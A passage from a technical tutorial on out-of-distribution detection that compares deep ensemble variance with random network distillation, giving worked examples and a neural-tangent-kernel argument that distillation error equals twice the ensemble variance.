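Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement contains information that a single network's uncertainty does not. They measured uncertainty by one minus the sum of squared class probabilities, which is the chance that two labels drawn from the prediction would differ. With this measure,

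ensemble uncertainty = ensemble variance + average member uncertainty,

where the variance is summed over classes. Take four members that assign 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 to the first of two classes. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class, with an uncertainty of 0.50. The members' own uncertainty averages 0.02, and the variance supplies the other 0.48.

One study compared the variance between members' predictions on familiar and shifted images, using five-member ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As expected, variance was higher on the shifted images. But when the study compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference in variance fell to a few percent or was not statistically significant.

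Variance can still serve as a score, since it rises on shifted images. But it rises because individual members become less certain, which the entropy of a single network would also show. Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference does give higher variance on OOD data after the same adjustment. The problem therefore comes from how deep ensembles approximate Bayesian inference, and doesn't necessarily affect every measure of epistemic uncertainty.

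Their shifted images all belonged to known classes, so the result concerns covariate shift. Some images came from new test sets collected in the same way as the originals, some came from other image sources, and some had artificial blur or noise. Xia and Bouganis found a similar pattern with unknown classes. At a given average member entropy, mutual information was about the same in and out of distribution, though slightly higher on textures.

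Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four small networks (ResNet-18) with one larger network (WideResNet-18-4) of nearly equal overall performance. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Under the squared-error score they used, the expected improvement from averaging equals the ensemble variance, so inputs with high variance are largely those on which a larger network would also do better.

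Across many architectures, ensembles and single networks showed the same relation between performance on familiar data and performance on shifted data. Ensembles gained only as much accuracy on shifted images as one would expect from their accuracy on familiar images.

A larger network can thus match an ensemble's predictions, but it has no members from which to compute a variance. Detecting unknown classes with it requires another score, such as entropy or energy, and these experiments did not test how well that would work. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because training a single network to the same standard is not always easy.

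### The collapse of disagreement in large networks

Replacing the members with larger networks can reduce their disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. He first demonstrated it by training 24 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and combining them into sub-ensembles, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information computed from their averaged predictions fell toward zero, even on the OOD set, SVHN's images of house numbers.

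That fall follows from averaging, since the variance of an average shrinks as the group grows, however unfamiliar the input.

The AUROC also worsened slowly as the groups grew, which Kirsch attributes to the collapse. Sampling noise may be part of the cause, because there were fewer groups as their size rose. Averaging 12 independent predictions divides the variance at every input by 12, which alone would leave the order of the inputs unchanged. But by the Gaussian formula given earlier, the relative standard deviation of the variance estimate rises from 29% with 24 groups to 141% with two.

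Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so an ensemble of wide networks resembles an ensemble of ensembles. He tested this on MNIST with ensembles of ten networks that had two hidden layers of varying width. As width increased, accuracy stayed about the same and mutual information fell, both on digits and on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. But the AUROC for separating digits from clothing, which depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, improved slightly.

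The ranking sometimes gets worse as members get larger. Kirsch cites experiments by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became significantly worse with similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. Whether or not the ranking changes, a threshold chosen for small members is unsafe for large ones. A detector that keeps its old threshold after a switch to wider networks may stop flagging out-of-distribution inputs even though its AUROC is unchanged.

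Kirsch looked for disagreement within a single network by training masks that selected ten sub-networks from one of the widest MNIST networks. Each sub-network was accurate on the digits and as different as possible from the others. Their mutual information was nearly as high as that of ten separately trained networks, but their predictive entropy detected images of clothing less well than the original network's softmax entropy. Kirsch considers these results consistent with his hypothesis but not proof of it.

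He also suggests that infinitely wide members would all compute the same function. This holds only if the random outputs the networks have before training are removed. With ordinary initialization, some variance remains at infinite width, and Zanger and colleagues relate this variance to distillation error.

### Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

A score that measured only epistemic uncertainty would rise for foreign numerals but not for smudged digits. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether current methods achieve this separation. They implemented 19 methods and, for the 12 that produce a distribution over predictions, split the predictive entropy into average entropy (the aleatoric estimate) and mutual information (the epistemic estimate). They computed the rank correlation between the two estimates across images. A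 correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates rank the images identically.

On ImageNet, the correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all 12 methods, including deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for 11 of them. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has fewer examples of them to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part at no more than 0.45, using a related way of splitting the uncertainty. The rest arises because the methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so a threshold on mutual information will flag many images that are ambiguous but not out of distribution.

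The benchmark also tested OOD detection, using ImageNet photographs with mild artificial corruption as the OOD set. Deep ensembles ranked third among 18 methods, but the benchmark ranked each method by its best result across up to 14 scores, and for many methods the best score was not a measure of disagreement. Shallow ensembles, whose members share every layer except the last, ranked second, but they did no better than an ordinary single network when scored by mutual information, which measures disagreement.

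The top-ranked method was the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a network's internal features lie from those of the known classes. It had almost no correlation with disagreement among human annotators, the benchmark's standard for aleatoric uncertainty, and its rank correlation with an ordinary network's softmax score was only 0.15. However, the method was tuned on corruptions of the same severity as the test, and its advantage disappeared one severity level higher. Still, the low correlation between the two scores is evidence that separately built scores can distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which splitting one ensemble's entropy did not do.

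*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) supports the same approach on text. Its classifier has several output heads, whose disagreement gives the epistemic estimate, and a separate head trained to predict aleatoric uncertainty. Removing the separate head lowered the correlation that measures the quality of the aleatoric estimate from 0.785 to 0.356, but didn't change the corresponding figure for the epistemic estimate. Five different heads also exposed more epistemic uncertainty than fifteen identical ones.

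Mucsányi and colleagues caution that they used only two image classification datasets and networks trained to convergence on plentiful data. Epistemic uncertainty might be easier to isolate where data are scarce. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that splitting the entropy remains the default despite its known failures, because the proposed alternatives lack systematic testing. They also note that the advantage of ensembles over approximate Bayesian methods narrows once the members are calibrated.

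### The objection that uncertainty answers the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that even a perfect separation would not be enough, because uncertainty about the label differs from uncertainty about where the input came from. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure of the label. When the paper's experiments used these photographs as the in-distribution data, uncertainty scores separated them from unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about images of striped textures as about ordinary photographs, and detection was close to chance.

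The paper extends the objection to ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty. It argues that with unlimited in-distribution data, uncertainty about a model's parameters disappears and its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero everywhere. OOD inputs still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't be a measure of them. The paper illustrates this with an experiment in which the features of a trained network were fixed and a final layer was fitted to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, with an approximate distribution over that layer's weights. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the level of a single network.

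The argument assumes that enough data would determine every parameter. This is plausible for one final layer on fixed features, but it fails in the two-weight model, where examples with x₂ = 0 never determine w₂, however many there are. Young's example of a hidden bit, described earlier, illustrates the same point about uncertainty in general. So whether more data make a deep ensemble a worse detector depends on whether they also constrain its members on unfamiliar inputs. The final-layer experiment does not test this because it did not use an ensemble.

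An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty does not directly estimate where an image came from, but it can still be useful. Hofman and colleagues show that it can detect distant OOD images better than a single-network baseline. If the alarm is meant to stop a system from acting on unreliable predictions, doubt about the label is close to what the operator needs. The indirect measure is least adequate when the operator must know about every unfamiliar input, since members that share a bias can agree on a confident prediction and raise no alarm.

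### Checks before relying on ensemble variance

A practitioner can find out which of these problems affect a particular ensemble with three checks, none of which requires training more members.

A plot of ensemble variance should include ordinary test inputs, ambiguous test inputs, and several known OOD sets, some similar to the training data and some very different from it. A logarithmic axis helps because variances often span several orders of magnitude. If the variances of the ambiguous and OOD inputs overlap, the score is partly measuring aleatoric uncertainty. Each OOD set needs its own AUROC, since an average would hide exceptions like ImageNet-O.

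The data used to compare methods should come from the intended application. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted their ranking on ImageNet for nine of 13 tasks, with rank correlations below 0.5.

It is useful to compare the variance with the entropy and energy of each member, which require no extra forward passes. It is best to report the average and spread of the AUROC across all members, because one network can be unusually good or bad. In the experiment by Xia and Bouganis, single-network entropy had an average FPR95 of 64.8% on random noise, and two standard deviations across the five networks equalled 22.8 percentage points.

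One can test whether variance adds information by sorting inputs into narrow bins by average member uncertainty, as Abe and colleagues do. If in-distribution and OOD inputs in the same bin have similar variance, variance adds little to the average. If the OOD inputs have clearly higher variance, combining variance with the average may work better than using either score alone.

Ensemble members can agree confidently on nonsense. To test for this, one can give the ensemble inputs such as blank images, static, stripes, shuffled image tiles and pictures from an unrelated task, then measure the share of each kind whose variance is below the median for ordinary test data. Half of the ordinary inputs fall below that median by definition, so a share near or above 50% means that the ensemble treats that kind of nonsense as familiar.

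The predicted classes can help explain the result. If all members label stripes as "zebra", they have probably learned the same shortcut. Training more members in the same way makes the variance estimate more precise, but the new members are likely to learn the shortcut too.

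## Training a random network distillation detector

Building an RND detector takes five steps, none of which uses labels.

1. Normalize the inputs, using statistics from the training set.
2. Create a target network with random weights and K scalar outputs, called heads, and freeze it.
3. Create a predictor network with different random weights and train it to match the target's outputs on the training inputs.
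4. Score a new input by the squared difference between predictor and target, averaged over the heads.
5. Flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold chosen on in-distribution data that the predictor did not train on.

If g is the target and u is the predictor, the score of an input x is

(1/K) Σ (uₖ(x) − gₖ(x))².

Training minimizes the same quantity, the mean squared error across heads, over the training inputs. For example, suppose there are four heads and the predictor's errors on a familiar image are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The score is 0.03/4 = 0.0075. On an unfamiliar image the errors are 0.8, 0.2, 1.0 and 0, so the score is 1.68/4 = 0.42. The last head has a smaller error on the unfamiliar image, so a detector with only that head would have given the familiar image the higher score.

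Training doesn't use labels, so an ambiguous label can't raise the score. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 gets a low score if the training set contains enough similar smudges.

### Preparing the inputs

The target network is frozen, so it can't adjust its weights to the scale of the data as an ordinary network can. Burda and colleagues warn that without normalization, the target's outputs may hardly vary across inputs and so carry little information about them. They subtract the mean from each input dimension, divide by the standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. Both the target and the predictor receive the same normalized values.

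If a target computes tanh(0.8x + 0.3) and all training inputs lie between 0 and 0.01, its outputs lie between 0.291 and 0.299, where the curve is almost a straight line. A predictor that learns this line will also be nearly right far outside the training data. At x = 0.05, five times the largest training input, it is off by only 0.0004. Differences in units cause a related problem. If one column of a table is income in dollars and another is age in years, a target given unnormalized inputs depends almost entirely on income, and an impossible age may go unnoticed. A quick check is to compute the standard deviation of each target head's output over the training set. A value near zero means the head barely responds to the input.

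The means and standard deviations should stay fixed after training. If a faulty camera darkens every image, recomputing the mean on the new images would remove the shift that the detector should find. Clipping hides how extreme a value is, because values 6 and 600 standard deviations above the mean both become 5. A separate range check can catch such extremes. Pixels that never vary in training have a standard deviation of zero. Adding a tiny constant to the divisor avoids division by zero, but then even the slightest grey in a corner that was always black in training becomes 5.

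The detector can work on raw inputs or on the internal features of the task network. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) apply RND to features from the frozen encoder that a robot's policy (its control network) uses to process observations. They argue that unusual features predict failure better than unusual raw observations do, and that a pretrained encoder lets RND train on a small dataset. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) also replaces raw states with learned features.

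The encoder may discard what makes an input unusual. For example, if RND uses features from the car-and-truck classifier described earlier, it might give a dog a low uncertainty score. Raw inputs avoid this loss but include many details irrelevant to the task. If the encoder learned from labels, the detector depends on them indirectly, even though distillation doesn't use them.

### Four sources of prediction error

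Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a network's prediction error may be high.

- Too little data: the network saw few similar examples.
- A stochastic target: the quantity to be predicted is partly random.
- Misspecification: the network lacks necessary information, or its architecture can't represent the target function.
- Failed optimization: training doesn't find the best predictor that the architecture allows.

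Among the sources of prediction error, only a lack of training data indicates that an input is novel. RND eliminates error from randomness by using a deterministic target, and it eliminates error from misspecification if the predictor's architecture can represent the target. The design does not guarantee that optimization succeeds, so part of the error on a familiar input may come from incomplete training.

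A stochastic target can greatly reduce performance, as Burda and colleagues found on video games. They kept the rest of their RND method fixed but trained the predictor to match the target's output on the next observation, given the current observation and the agent's action. The games randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so the next observation was partly unpredictable. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. Its final average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND. In an OOD detector, the same kind of error would cause permanent false alarms on familiar inputs.

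Mistakes in the code can bring this randomness back. A target with dropout left on gives a different output each time. If the target uses batch normalization in training mode, its output depends on the other inputs in the batch. Both networks must receive the same altered image when random cropping or other augmentation is used. Misspecification can also return, for example if the predictor receives a lower-resolution copy of the image or is much smaller than the target.

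An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, which is also a deterministic prediction task. But its architecture may be unable to reproduce every input, so misspecification can remain. When Burda and colleagues used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the exploration bonus, the agent did worse than with RND but better than with no bonus.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" uses MNIST digits to test whether distillation error depends on the amount of training data from a class. Each training set had the same total number of images, split in varying proportions between zeros and one other digit class. The predictor's error on unseen images of the other class fell as more examples of that class were included in training.

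A novelty score should behave this way, and the fall can't be due to a larger training set because the total was fixed. But the results are average errors rather than an AUROC, and an average can fall steadily while the scores of individual familiar and unfamiliar images still overlap. The test also provides little evidence about subtler shifts, such as a change in pen or scanner.

### Choosing the target and the predictor

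RND can't detect out-of-distribution inputs if the target is too simple. Suppose the target is 0.5x + 1, the predictor is ax + b, and the training inputs are x = 0 and x = 2. The target outputs 1 and 2, and the only line through both points has a = 0.5 and b = 1. At x = 100, which is 50 times the largest training input, the target and predictor both output 51, so the score is zero.

Adding units that are inactive on the training data can produce errors on new inputs. Let the target be 0.5x + 1 + 0.4 max(0, x − 5), and let the predictor start with an extra unit, −0.2 max(0, x − 8). Training still gives a = 0.5 and b = 1, but it can't change the predictor's extra unit, which has a gradient of zero at both training inputs. At x = 100 the target outputs 89 and the predictor 32.6, so the squared error is about 3,181. But at x = 4 the error is still zero, because neither extra unit is active there.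 A real network has many such units with their bends in different places, which makes such blind spots smaller but doesn't rule them out.

A more complex target may need a larger predictor. The theoretical result of Zanger and colleagues assumes that both networks have the same architecture, while Römer and colleagues make the predictor slightly larger so that it can fit the target well on in-distribution data. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024), however, lists identical architectures among the common practices that can make RND's scores inconsistent. None of this is a controlled test of predictor size. A predictor the same size as the target or slightly larger is a reasonable starting point. To check how well it fits, one can divide its held-out error by the variance of the target's outputs. A ratio near 1 means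 that the predictor does no better than always outputting the target's average, so it is too small or poorly trained.

#### Whether the predictor could copy the target

A predictor with the same architecture as the target could in principle copy it exactly, which would make the score zero on every input. Burda and colleagues raise this objection but answer that standard gradient-based training did not generalize to that extent in the MNIST test.

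The two-weight model used earlier for ensembles shows why a copy can exist without training ever reaching it. Both networks compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every training input has x₂ = 0. Suppose the target's w₂ is 0.9 and the predictor's starts at −0.5. Training matches w₁ but never changes w₂, so the squared error at (2, 1) stays at (0.9 + 0.5)² = 1.96 however long training lasts. (Even a linear target works here, because the unfamiliar input varies in a direction in which the training data do not.)

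Random network distillation depends on the target and predictor networks starting from different weights. If a script resets the random seed to the same value before creating each network, and their architectures are the same, the predictor starts as an exact copy of the target and every score is zero.

Weight decay harms random network distillation less than it harms an ensemble, whose disagreement it removes in the two-weight model. Because the target is frozen, weight decay pulls only the predictor's w₂ toward zero, and the error at (2, 1) falls from 1.96 to 0.81. Averaged over random starting weights of equal variance, the error falls by half.

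The objection is stronger when the training data are more varied. If a few training inputs had a nonzero x₂, the predictor would learn the target's w₂ and match the target on every input. Neither the MNIST test nor the two-weight model shows how closely a large predictor would copy its target after training on millions of diverse images.

#### How many heads and how many pairs

Each head provides another estimate of novelty. According to Zanger and colleagues, the errors of different heads are independent Gaussian draws in infinitely wide networks, even though the heads share their hidden layers. With K heads, the relative standard deviation of the score over random initializations is then √(2/K), which is 71% for four heads, 25% for 32 and 6% for 512. The score from four heads is thus as noisy as the variance of five ensemble members, and K heads match K + 1 members. But an extra head requires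 only a few more weights in the last layer of each network, whereas an extra member requires a whole network. Burda and colleagues had already likened the heads to members of an ensemble.

In networks of ordinary width, shared hidden layers can make the heads err together. If the squared errors of any two heads have correlation ρ, the relative standard deviation becomes

√(2(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K),

which approaches √(2ρ) as K grows. With ρ = 0.1, that limit is 45%, and 512 heads are no better than several dozen for most purposes. Averaging over four separately initialized target–predictor pairs would halve it.

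Separate pairs also help with blind spots. In the example with the extra units, the bends at x = 5 and x = 8 belong to the hidden layer. More heads on the same networks would give those units different output weights but leave the bends where they are, so every head would have zero error at x = 4. A new pair has its bends elsewhere. It is sensible to add heads first, because they add little computation, and then to train two or three pairs and compare their AUROCs. If the AUROCs differ a lot, averaging more pairs is worth the additional training.

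### When to stop training

Training reduces the error faster for common kinds of variation than for rare ones. For example, suppose the initial weights of a linear predictor differ from those of a linear target by 1 in each of four independent input directions. With small gradient steps, the squared error in a direction shrinks as exp(−2λt), where λ is the average squared size of the training inputs in that direction and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The table shows the score of a new input of size 1 in each direction.

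| Variation in the training data | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (λ = 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Uncommon (λ = 0.01) | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Barely present (λ = 0.0001) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Absent (λ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At t = 10, the detector would score uncommon but familiar inputs almost the same as new ones. By t = 1,000, it no longer makes that error. At t = 10,000, the predictor has also learned most of a variation that is barely present in the training data, perhaps through sensor noise or a few stray images. If the OOD inputs differ from the training data mainly in that variation, the longer training has removed most of the signal. Only a variation that is completely absent from the training data keeps its full score, and with real datasets there may be few of those.

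Researchers in reinforcement learning often report such fading. In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) say that RND has two serious drawbacks, one of which is that the signal disappears as the predictor adapts. Yang and colleagues also find that after long training the scores no longer separate frequently visited states from rarely visited ones. When Burda and colleagues ran many copies of a game in parallel, they slowed the predictor's learning by training it on only a quarter of the observations.

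Part of the fading in these experiments is correct behaviour, because the agent keeps collecting observations and once-novel states become familiar. This doesn't happen when a detector is trained on a fixed dataset. There is also no general theoretical reason to stop training early. Zanger and colleagues' result is for a predictor trained to convergence, whose expected error on unfamiliar inputs can remain above zero.

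The practical way to decide when to stop training is to save the predictor at intervals and compare the saved versions on held-out in-distribution inputs and a few OOD sets. These OOD sets must differ from the ones used in the final evaluation, or the result will be too favourable. A fall in the OOD scores is harmless by itself, since the AUROC depends only on how they rank against the in-distribution scores. Training has gone on too long if the AUROC drops while the training error is still falling. Without OOD data, one can watch the highest few percent of held-out scores and stop when they level off, because the inputs with those scores will cause the false alarms.

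### Setting the threshold

The predictor usually fits its training inputs better than new inputs from the same distribution, so a threshold based on training errors would be too low and the detector would raise too many false alarms. A threshold based on held-out errors avoids this bias.

Conformal prediction gives an exact rule for choosing the threshold. Given n held-out scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. With 99 held-out scores and δ = 5%, that is the 95th smallest. A new in-distribution score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the held-out scores, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets, and the method does not guarantee how many OOD inputs the detector will catch.

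This reasoning requires the held-out inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, but consecutive camera frames are not. Römer and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole runs in which the robot succeeded. They sum the scores over a short sliding window because their robot policies can often cope with a brief disturbance. Their threshold varies with time elapsed in the task because scores tend to be lowest at the beginning. The tolerated rate is then the share of successful runs with at least one false alarm, which matters more to an operator than the share of frames.

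A threshold is valid only for the detector whose scores were used to set it, because a new random target or a different formula can change the scale of the scores. Burda and colleagues sum the squared differences over heads instead of averaging them, and Römer and colleagues also take the square root. Neither choice changes the ranking of inputs for a single pair of networks.

### Proposals to change the target

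Several later methods keep the comparison between predictor and target but change what the predictor has to learn. Yang and colleagues wanted to correct two faults in RND when it is used as an exploration bonus. Before training, RND gives uneven scores to states that are equally new, and after long training its scores don't reflect how often each state occurred.

Distributional RND uses several frozen targets. Each time an input occurs in training, the algorithm picks one target at random and trains the predictor to match that target's output. The predictor can't match all the targets, so it learns the average of the outputs it has seen for that input. After n occurrences, the expected squared distance between this average and the true average of all the targets is the variance among the targets divided by n. The distance therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the input occurred. The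 final score combines the distance with an estimate of 1/√n.

In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the scores from the ideal distribution. Before training, the divergence from uniform scores was 0.0377 for RND and 0.0070 for their method. After training, the divergence from 1/√n was 0.0946 for RND and 0.0476 for their method, but each figure had an uncertainty of about 0.04, so the evidence for an improvement after training is weak.

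Uneven initial scores matter for OOD detection because training may change the predictor little on unfamiliar inputs. But the analysis by Yang and colleagues gives no reason to expect that more targets would improve the ranking of inputs. For linear networks, they show that the expected initial score is proportional to 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of targets. Moving from one target to ten therefore lowers it by 45% at every input, which leaves the order unchanged. A detector also only has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so it benefits less than an exploring agent from an accurate count of how often an input has been seen.

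Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, replace the set of targets with a normal distribution. A frozen random network supplies the mean for each input, and each training label is a random draw around that mean. In practice, the variance σ² is the same for all inputs. The score is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the mean. With σ² = 1, an ideal predictor has an expected score of 1 for an input it has seen once and 0.01 for one it has seen 100 times. As σ² approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary RND.

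This deliberately reintroduces a stochastic target. The noise makes the predictor harder to train but otherwise does little harm, because the score uses the known mean instead of the noisy draw. Fang and colleagues argue that the score is at most σ²/n plus the expected squared distance between the current predictor and the ideal one. But under their assumptions that second term equals the score plus σ²/n, so the bound holds for any predictor. The score falls with n only if training brings the predictor close to the ideal.

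On a fixed dataset, if the algorithm draws new noise in every pass, n depends on the number of passes as well as the number of examples, and long training averages the noise away. Drawing the noise once per example and storing it would preserve the count of examples. Fang and colleagues' method did well in their exploration tests, but its value for OOD detection still needs a direct test.

Pecháč and colleagues address a different weakness: RND detected large changes in the game screen but hardly registered small ones. They attribute this to the random target's features, so they train the target as well. In one version, the target learns to give the same output for two altered copies of one screen and outputs a fixed distance apart for two different screens. The alterations include random noise and masked tiles. This training moves the outputs for similar screens further apart, so the predictor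 has a harder task and the signal fades more slowly. In ten games with sparse rewards, their methods generally learned faster and reached higher scores than the baselines.

A trained target could help a detector find small defects, but it may learn to ignore the alterations used in its training. A target trained to ignore masked tiles, for example, is a poor choice for detecting a blocked camera. Pecháč and colleagues train the target and predictor together because their agent keeps seeing new screens. With a fixed dataset, one can train the target first and then freeze it, so that the predictor has a stable function to match. The theory that connects distillation error with ensemble variance assumes a random target, so it doesn't cover trained ones.

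### Novelty that is irrelevant to the task

Distillation error can also rise when inputs change in a way that doesn't matter to the task, such as a new background. The detector then flags many inputs that the model handles correctly. One can measure this by labelling a sample of flagged inputs and computing the model's accuracy on them.

Using the task network's features helps if that network has learned to ignore backgrounds. Römer and colleagues also found a second condition useful, since a robot can succeed in many situations it has never seen. Their system samples many possible action sequences from the policy and measures the entropy of the actions at each future step. They prefer entropy to variance because a robot may reasonably pass an obstacle on either side. The sampled actions then form two tight groups that are far apart, which gives low entropy but large variance.

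The system predicts failure only when both the distillation error and the action entropy exceed their thresholds, so it can't raise more false alarms than either condition would alone. In five simulated and real environments, it distinguished failures from harmless novelty better than existing methods did, and it predicted failures earlier.

The combination misses unfamiliar inputs on which the policy is confidently wrong. A classifier that raised an alarm only when both distillation error and softmax entropy were high would also miss its confident errors, and neural networks are often confident on inputs unlike their training data. If such errors are serious, it is safer to raise an alarm whenever distillation error is high and use the second score to decide which alarms a person should check first.

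## Why distillation error can stand in for ensemble variance

A random network distillation (RND) detector contains no ensemble and never uses the labels, so it isn't obvious why its error should match the variance of networks trained on those labels. Burda and colleagues gave a first argument when they introduced RND. They considered a kind of ensemble, proposed by Osband and colleagues, in which each member is the sum of two networks. One has frozen random weights, and training adjusts the other until the sum fits the labels.

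Suppose every label is zero. If the frozen network outputs 0.7 at a training input, the trained network has to output −0.7 there. Apart from the sign, it imitates a random network, as an RND predictor does, and the sum of the two networks' outputs is the distillation error. Burda and colleagues therefore treat each head as one member of an ensemble that fits zeros. If the members' average prediction is zero, as it should be, the mean squared error over heads estimates the variance of that ensemble.

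This argument applies to ensembles trained to predict zeros, but the ensembles people use predict things like house prices or digits. In a paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, Zanger and colleagues extend the argument to these ensembles for infinitely wide networks. They build on an earlier result by Lee and colleagues, which implies that the variance of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks doesn't depend on the labels.

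### How training changes a very wide network

When gradient descent corrects a network's output at a training input x₁, it changes weights that also affect the output at other inputs. The size of the change at another input x depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) Θ(x, x₁), the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at x and x₁. For example, if Θ(x₁, x₁) = 2 and Θ(x, x₁) = 1.2, a small step that raises the output at x₁ by 0.2 raises the output at x by 0.2 × 1.2/2 = 0.12.

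In a network of finite width, the gradients that make up the NTK depend on the current weights, so the NTK differs between random starts and changes during training. Both effects shrink as the hidden layers get wider. With more hidden units contributing to the NTK, their random differences average out, so separate random starts give more similar kernels. Each weight also has to move less to produce the same change in the output, so the NTK changes less during training. In the infinite-width limit, every random start has the same NTK, which stays constant during training.

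Training is then a linear process with an exact solution. Let f₀ be the network's output before training. If the network trains to convergence with squared loss on one input x₁ with label y, its final output at x is

f₀(x) + a(y − f₀(x₁)), where a = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁).

The trained network is thus its starting function plus a correction. With many training inputs, the formula has the same form, but a becomes a list of coefficients, one per training input, computed from the NTK between all pairs of inputs.

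Setting x = x₁ gives a = 1 and an output of y, as it should for a network that fits its training data. This check is useful for anyone implementing the preprint's formula, because the version in the main text has a sign error. The appendix has the correct version.

### Why the labels drop out

Suppose a = 0.6 and two ensemble members start from different random weights. Before training, member A outputs 0.5 at x₁ and 0.7 at x, and member B outputs −1.0 at x₁ and −0.4 at x.

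If the label at x₁ is 3, A has to rise by 2.5 there, so it rises by 1.5 at x and ends at 2.2. B has to rise by 4.0, so it rises by 2.4 at x and ends at 2.0. The gap between them at x is 0.2. If the label is 10 instead, A ends at 6.4 and B at 6.2, so the gap is still 0.2.

The label adds the same amount, a·y, to every member's prediction at x, so it changes the ensemble's average but not its spread. The spread comes from the part of each member's random initial prediction that training doesn't remove, f₀(x) − a·f₀(x₁), which is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B.

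To compute the variance of this remainder, one needs to know how the untrained outputs vary across random starts. The initialization kernel κ(x, x₁) is the covariance of a network's untrained outputs at two inputs. (It is also called the NNGP kernel, for "neural network Gaussian process", because these outputs are jointly Gaussian in the infinite-width limit.) The ensemble variance at x is then

v(x) = κ(x, x) + a²κ(x₁, x₁) − 2aκ(x, x₁).

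The term κ(x, x) is the variance of the untrained networks' outputs at x. Training adds the second term, because correcting a random output at x₁ also changes the output at x. The last term accounts for the correlation between the two outputs. If they are strongly correlated, the correction at x₁ also removes most of the randomness at x.

The table shows the formula applied to two test inputs, one near x₁ and one far from it. For any input paired with itself, the NTK is 2 and the initialization kernel is 1.

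| | Near input | Distant input |
|---|---|---|
| NTK with x₁ | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Initialization kernel with x₁ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Coefficient a | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ensemble variance | 1 + 0.36 − 0.96 = 0.40 | 1 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.99 |
| Expected distillation error | 0.80 | 1.98 |

Before training, the variance was 1 everywhere. Training on x₁ removed all of it at x₁, 60% at the near input, and 1% at the distant one.

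The two-weight model used earlier provides a second check. Its gradient at an input is the input itself, so if the starting weights have variance 1, both kernels are inner products of the inputs. With one training input at (1, 0), the coefficient for (2, 1) is 2 and the variance is 5 + 4 − 8 = 1, which equals the variance of w₂, the weight that training never changes.

### Why the distillation error is twice the variance

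An RND predictor obeys the same equation as an ensemble member, with the target's outputs as its labels. Let network A be the predictor and network B the frozen target. The target outputs −1.0 at x₁, so the predictor's output there must fall by 1.5 to match. This lowers its output at x by 0.9, from 0.7 to −0.2. The target outputs −0.4 at x, so the error is 0.2.

This is the same as the gap between A and B when both trained on real labels. In general, if u₀ is the predictor's starting function and g is the target, the error after training is

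[u₀(x) − a·u₀(x₁)] − [g(x) − a·g(x₁)].

Each bracketed term is the part of one network's random initialization that would remain after training. The error of a single head therefore equals the difference between two trained ensemble members, one initialized with the predictor's weights and the other with the target's, even though the target is never trained.

The expected squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice their variance. Hence

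expected distillation error = 2 × ensemble variance.

Zanger and colleagues derive this by adding the initialization kernels of the predictor and the target. Their first equation for the equivalence omits the factor of two, but their proof sketch divides by it, and their later theorem on several heads includes it. A test of the result in code should give a ratio of 2.

The factor of two also clarifies the remark by Burda and colleagues. Each member of the ensemble they described is the sum of two random networks, so it starts with twice the variance of an ordinary member. The distillation error estimates the variance of that ensemble directly, but it has to be halved to estimate the variance of an ordinary ensemble.

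A constant factor doesn't change the AUROC, but a threshold set on ensemble variance must be doubled for use with distillation error. The factor also depends on the implementation. One that sums the squared errors over 128 heads instead of averaging them should give scores 256 times the ensemble variance.

### Matching heads to members

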